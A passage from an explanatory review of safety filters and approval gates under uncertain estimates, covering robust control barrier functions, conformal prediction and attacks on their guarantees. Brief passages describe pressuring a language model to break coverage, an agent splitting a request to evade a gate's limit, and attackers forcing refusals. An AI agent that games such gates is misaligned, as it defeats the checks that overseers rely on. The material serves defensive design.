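All of this requires the true state x, and the controller has only an estimate x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore use a stricter condition. If the estimate is off by at most ε, the command must satisfy

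A(x̂) + B(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) − ε(K_A + K_α + K_B‖u‖) ≥ 0.

Each K is the Lipschitz constant of one term, so the subtracted part is the most by which the first three terms could overstate the true value. A command that satisfies this condition therefore also satisfies the original one in the true state. The subtracted part includes the size of the command, ‖u‖, because an error in the estimated effect of a command grows with the command's size.

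Suppose a car travels at 23 metres per second (83 km/h) and can brake at 5.75 metres per second squared, so it needs 46 metres to stop. It estimates the gap to an obstacle at 50 metres, but this may be 5 metres too high. In the simplest version of the rule, the car brakes fully once h reaches zero. Under the ordinary rule, h = 50 − 46 = 4, so the car drives on. Only the gap is uncertain here, so the robust condition amounts to using a gap of 45 metres. This gives h = −1, so the car brakes at once.

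If the true gap is 45 metres, braking now is a metre too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 km/h. Under the ordinary rule, the car would brake 5 metres too late and hit it at about 27 km/h. A car that had followed the robust rule all along would have braked when the estimated gap was 51 metres and stopped in time. The proof covers only journeys that start in the safe region and always have a suitable command available.

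Dean and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over if it tips too far. A camera-based model trained on 800 images estimated its position and tilt. The ordinary filter let the vehicle leave the safe region. The robust filter, set to handle errors of up to 0.2, kept it inside, even though the largest error in that run was 0.201.

Large errors can leave no command that satisfies the stricter condition. In practice, engineers often add a term that lets the controller break the condition for a large penalty in its calculation, so that it always has some command to send. The original guarantee no longer applies when the controller breaks the condition. Dean and colleagues also point out that machine-learning research usually measures average error, whereas the proof requires a bound on the error in every state.

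### Avoiding obstacles without freezing

Requiring one command to be safe in every plausible state can also stop a robot from moving. If an obstacle may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, the robot should steer right in the first case and left in the second, so it may stall in front of the obstacle. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares filters that impose this requirement with filters that apply a correction at the estimated state, and adds two new ones. The first uses the worst plausible value for the system's own motion but only the estimated value for the command's effect. The second uses a neural network trained to imitate the first and then to intervene less.

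The next table gives results for 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights per filter past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres, at an error setting of 0.30.

| Filter | Collided or broke another limit | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Adaptive correction at the estimate | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One command for all plausible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
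| Worst case for the system's own motion | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned correction | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The comparison doesn't include Dean and colleagues' condition. The learned filter performed best overall but has no formal guarantee. After choosing a command, the filter it learned from can check whether that command is provably safe, although the check may fail.

Rober and colleagues also tried the learned filter on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They added a sideways error of 15 centimetres to its position. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the learned filter and in seven of ten with the ordinary one, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

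### Choosing the best action for the whole set

A system that chooses its own actions can look for the best one that is safe in every plausible state. This is robust optimisation, and in its basic form the system solves

minimise cost(a), subject to loss(a, x) ≤ L for every x in U.

The choice of U, the set of plausible inputs, strongly affects which actions are approved. Suppose a firm has ten positions, its limit on total exposure is 100, and each report may be 2 too low. If all ten could be wrong at once, the firm has to keep its reported total at or below 80. If at most three could be wrong, it can go up to 94. But if four turn out to be wrong, a reported total of 94 is really 102, which is over the limit.

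A set shaped to match the actual errors can let the gate approve more requests without covering fewer errors. Delattre and colleagues fitted three sets to the same faults, each covering about 95% of new ones. With a sphere, which allows the same total drift in any direction, the gate approved 45% of the requests that were safe throughout the set. With a box, which limits each number separately, it approved 48%. With a stretched sphere, which allows more drift in the numbers that tend to have larger errors, it approved 62%. The policy's unsafe approvals were about 3.8% with all three sets and came from faults that the sets didn't cover.

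### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose such a set from past errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. A firm with 99 past exposure reports, each later audited, could use it as follows.

1. Calculate how much each report understated the true exposure.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 95th smallest, say 3.8.
3. For a new report r, treat every exposure up to r + 3.8 as plausible.

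A gate with a limit of 100 would then approve reports up to 96.2. If the new case is the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the true exposure is in the set. In general, with n past cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the firm takes the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

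The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases were equally likely to come in any order. As *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes, the guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model that makes the predictions, though a poor model produces larger sets.

*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) trains the shape of the set to suit the decision it will inform. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) calculates how well a predicted path meets a safety rule in the worst case within the set, and triggers a safety override if the result is negative.

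The 95% is an average, which limits its value for safety. Coverage could be 99% for ordinary clients and 60% for the tenth of clients that are hedge funds, and the average would still be about 95%. Actual coverage also varies with the past cases the firm happens to have. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives the distribution of this variation. With 99 past cases, actual coverage is typically within about two points of 95%.

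### When an attacker picks the cases

The ranking argument fails when someone chooses the new case to have a large error. In the example, a client who hides 10 is always outside the set, because 10 is more than 3.8. A client doesn't need to falsify anything, though. If honest reports are too low by more than 3.8 in 5% of cases, and the client can recognise those cases, he can submit only them. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) explains that the guarantee can fail this way whenever the choice of cases depends on the data, even without an attacker.

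*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) says that the usual guarantee for a single new case is impossible without exchangeability. Recent work therefore offers weaker guarantees or adds an assumption about the attacker.

Robust conformal methods most often add the assumption that the attacker can change an input only by a limited amount, and they use the worst case within that limit. If an attacker can lower a report by at most 2 beyond its ordinary error, the firm adds 5.8 instead of 3.8. The larger set still covers any true value that the original set would have covered without the attack, so the 95% coverage holds again. This method is the bounded-error rule with an extra allowance for ordinary error, and it fails in the same way when the attacker exceeds the bound.

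Finding the worst case for a neural network takes a lot of computation. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one randomly altered copy of each input. Its guarantee under attack is an average over that random noise, so a deterministic gate that reused the same noise would lose the guarantee, because an attacker can break it when the noise is fixed. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) keeps the ordinary, smaller prediction sets and calculates how far their coverage could fall for every size of attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that controlling a loss more general than whether the set contains the truth can require a worst-case calculation for every past case.

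Developers can also calibrate on inputs they have attacked themselves. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that a suitable attack during calibration can keep coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths. A different kind of attack can still succeed. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the attacker leaves the question unchanged and pressures a language model through its communication channel. Defences against altered inputs don't detect this, and calibrating separately for each group of questions left three of four models below their coverage target.

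Adaptive methods make no assumption about the cases. They enlarge the set after a miss and shrink it after a success, which keeps the long-run share of misses near the target. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) treats this as a repeated game in which an opponent freely picks each case after seeing earlier results. A lender with a 5% target could still miss on the five largest loans in every hundred. The lender also has to learn the true outcome soon after each decision, but may discover a hidden debt only when the borrower defaults.

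### Why safe actions get refused

Any gate that is safe for every state in U(r) has to refuse some safe actions. It must refuse an action that is unsafe in even one plausible state, because that state may be the true one. If the action is safe in the true state, the refusal is wrongful. Delattre and colleagues prove this for all gates, so better software can't remove these refusals without narrowing U(r).

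With a limit of 100 and errors of up to 4 in either direction, the gate always approves an action whose true value is 92 or less, because the report can't be above 96, the highest the gate accepts. Between 92 and 100, approval depends on the error. This range is twice as wide as the error bound, so halving the bound also halves the range.

Adding implausible states to the set can make the gate approve far fewer safe requests. In one CAGE test, the gate approved 17% of the requests that were safe in every plausible state. After Delattre and colleagues added eight labels that never occurred, it approved 0.2%.

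On ordinary traffic, CAGE with the exact test approved 57% of card transactions and 46% of server-monitoring decisions, and sent the rest to humans. Some of the decisions sent to humans were unsafe even if the reported inputs were correct. Checking the two errors together accounts for only a small part of these referrals, since 3.3% of card transactions and 10.9% of monitoring decisions passed the separate checks but failed the combined one. In other settings, the versions with learned networks sent 86 to 98% of decisions to humans.

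### After a refusal

A company with 10,000 card transactions a day would have to review about 4,300 of them by hand, which would take 215 hours of work each day at three minutes per transaction. Reviewers also need new evidence, because someone who sees only the original record can't tell whether its label is right. In the example with the score of 0.46, confirming that the score came from a credit check is enough to approve the transaction. A fresh score of 0.46 with a possible drift of only 0.05 would also be enough, since 0.51 is under both limits. The gate can calculate which facts would change its decision and request those first.

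A smaller action may be safe when the full one isn't. Suppose a firm's exposure limit is 100 and its reported exposure is 80, but the true figure could be as high as 84. The gate can't approve a deal of 20, but it can approve one of 16. It then has to add the 16 to its running total, or an agent could get the remaining 4 approved in a second request.

A moving system such as a car can't wait for a reviewer, so it needs a fallback action that is safe under the same uncertainty. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) keeps a backup controller ready and proves that, if estimation errors are bounded, the true system stays safe even though the controller receives only the estimate. This works only if the car switches to the backup early enough to prevent an accident.

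Refusing an action is unsafe when the situation gets worse without it. Suppose a tank may burst above 100 bar, and the rules allow operators to open a valve that releases toxic gas only above 95 bar. The gauge reads 97 and may be off by 5, so the true pressure is between 92 and 102. Opening the valve would break the rules if the pressure is 92, but the tank may burst if the pressure is 102 and the valve stays shut. A gate that checks only proposed actions would refuse to open the valve. It should also check the result of doing nothing, and if neither choice is safe across the whole range, it has to compare the harms. Here a gas release is probably better than an explosion, but that depends on how many people are nearby.

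An attacker may also want the gate to refuse. Delattre and colleagues selected requests close to the limit and raised CAGE's refusal rate from 41% to 99%, without causing any unsafe approvals. Limiting the number of requests from each source cut the refusal rate to 37% by dropping 84% of the attacker's requests. Such a limit protects a payment service reasonably well, but it doesn't help a plant that shuts down after a single refusal.
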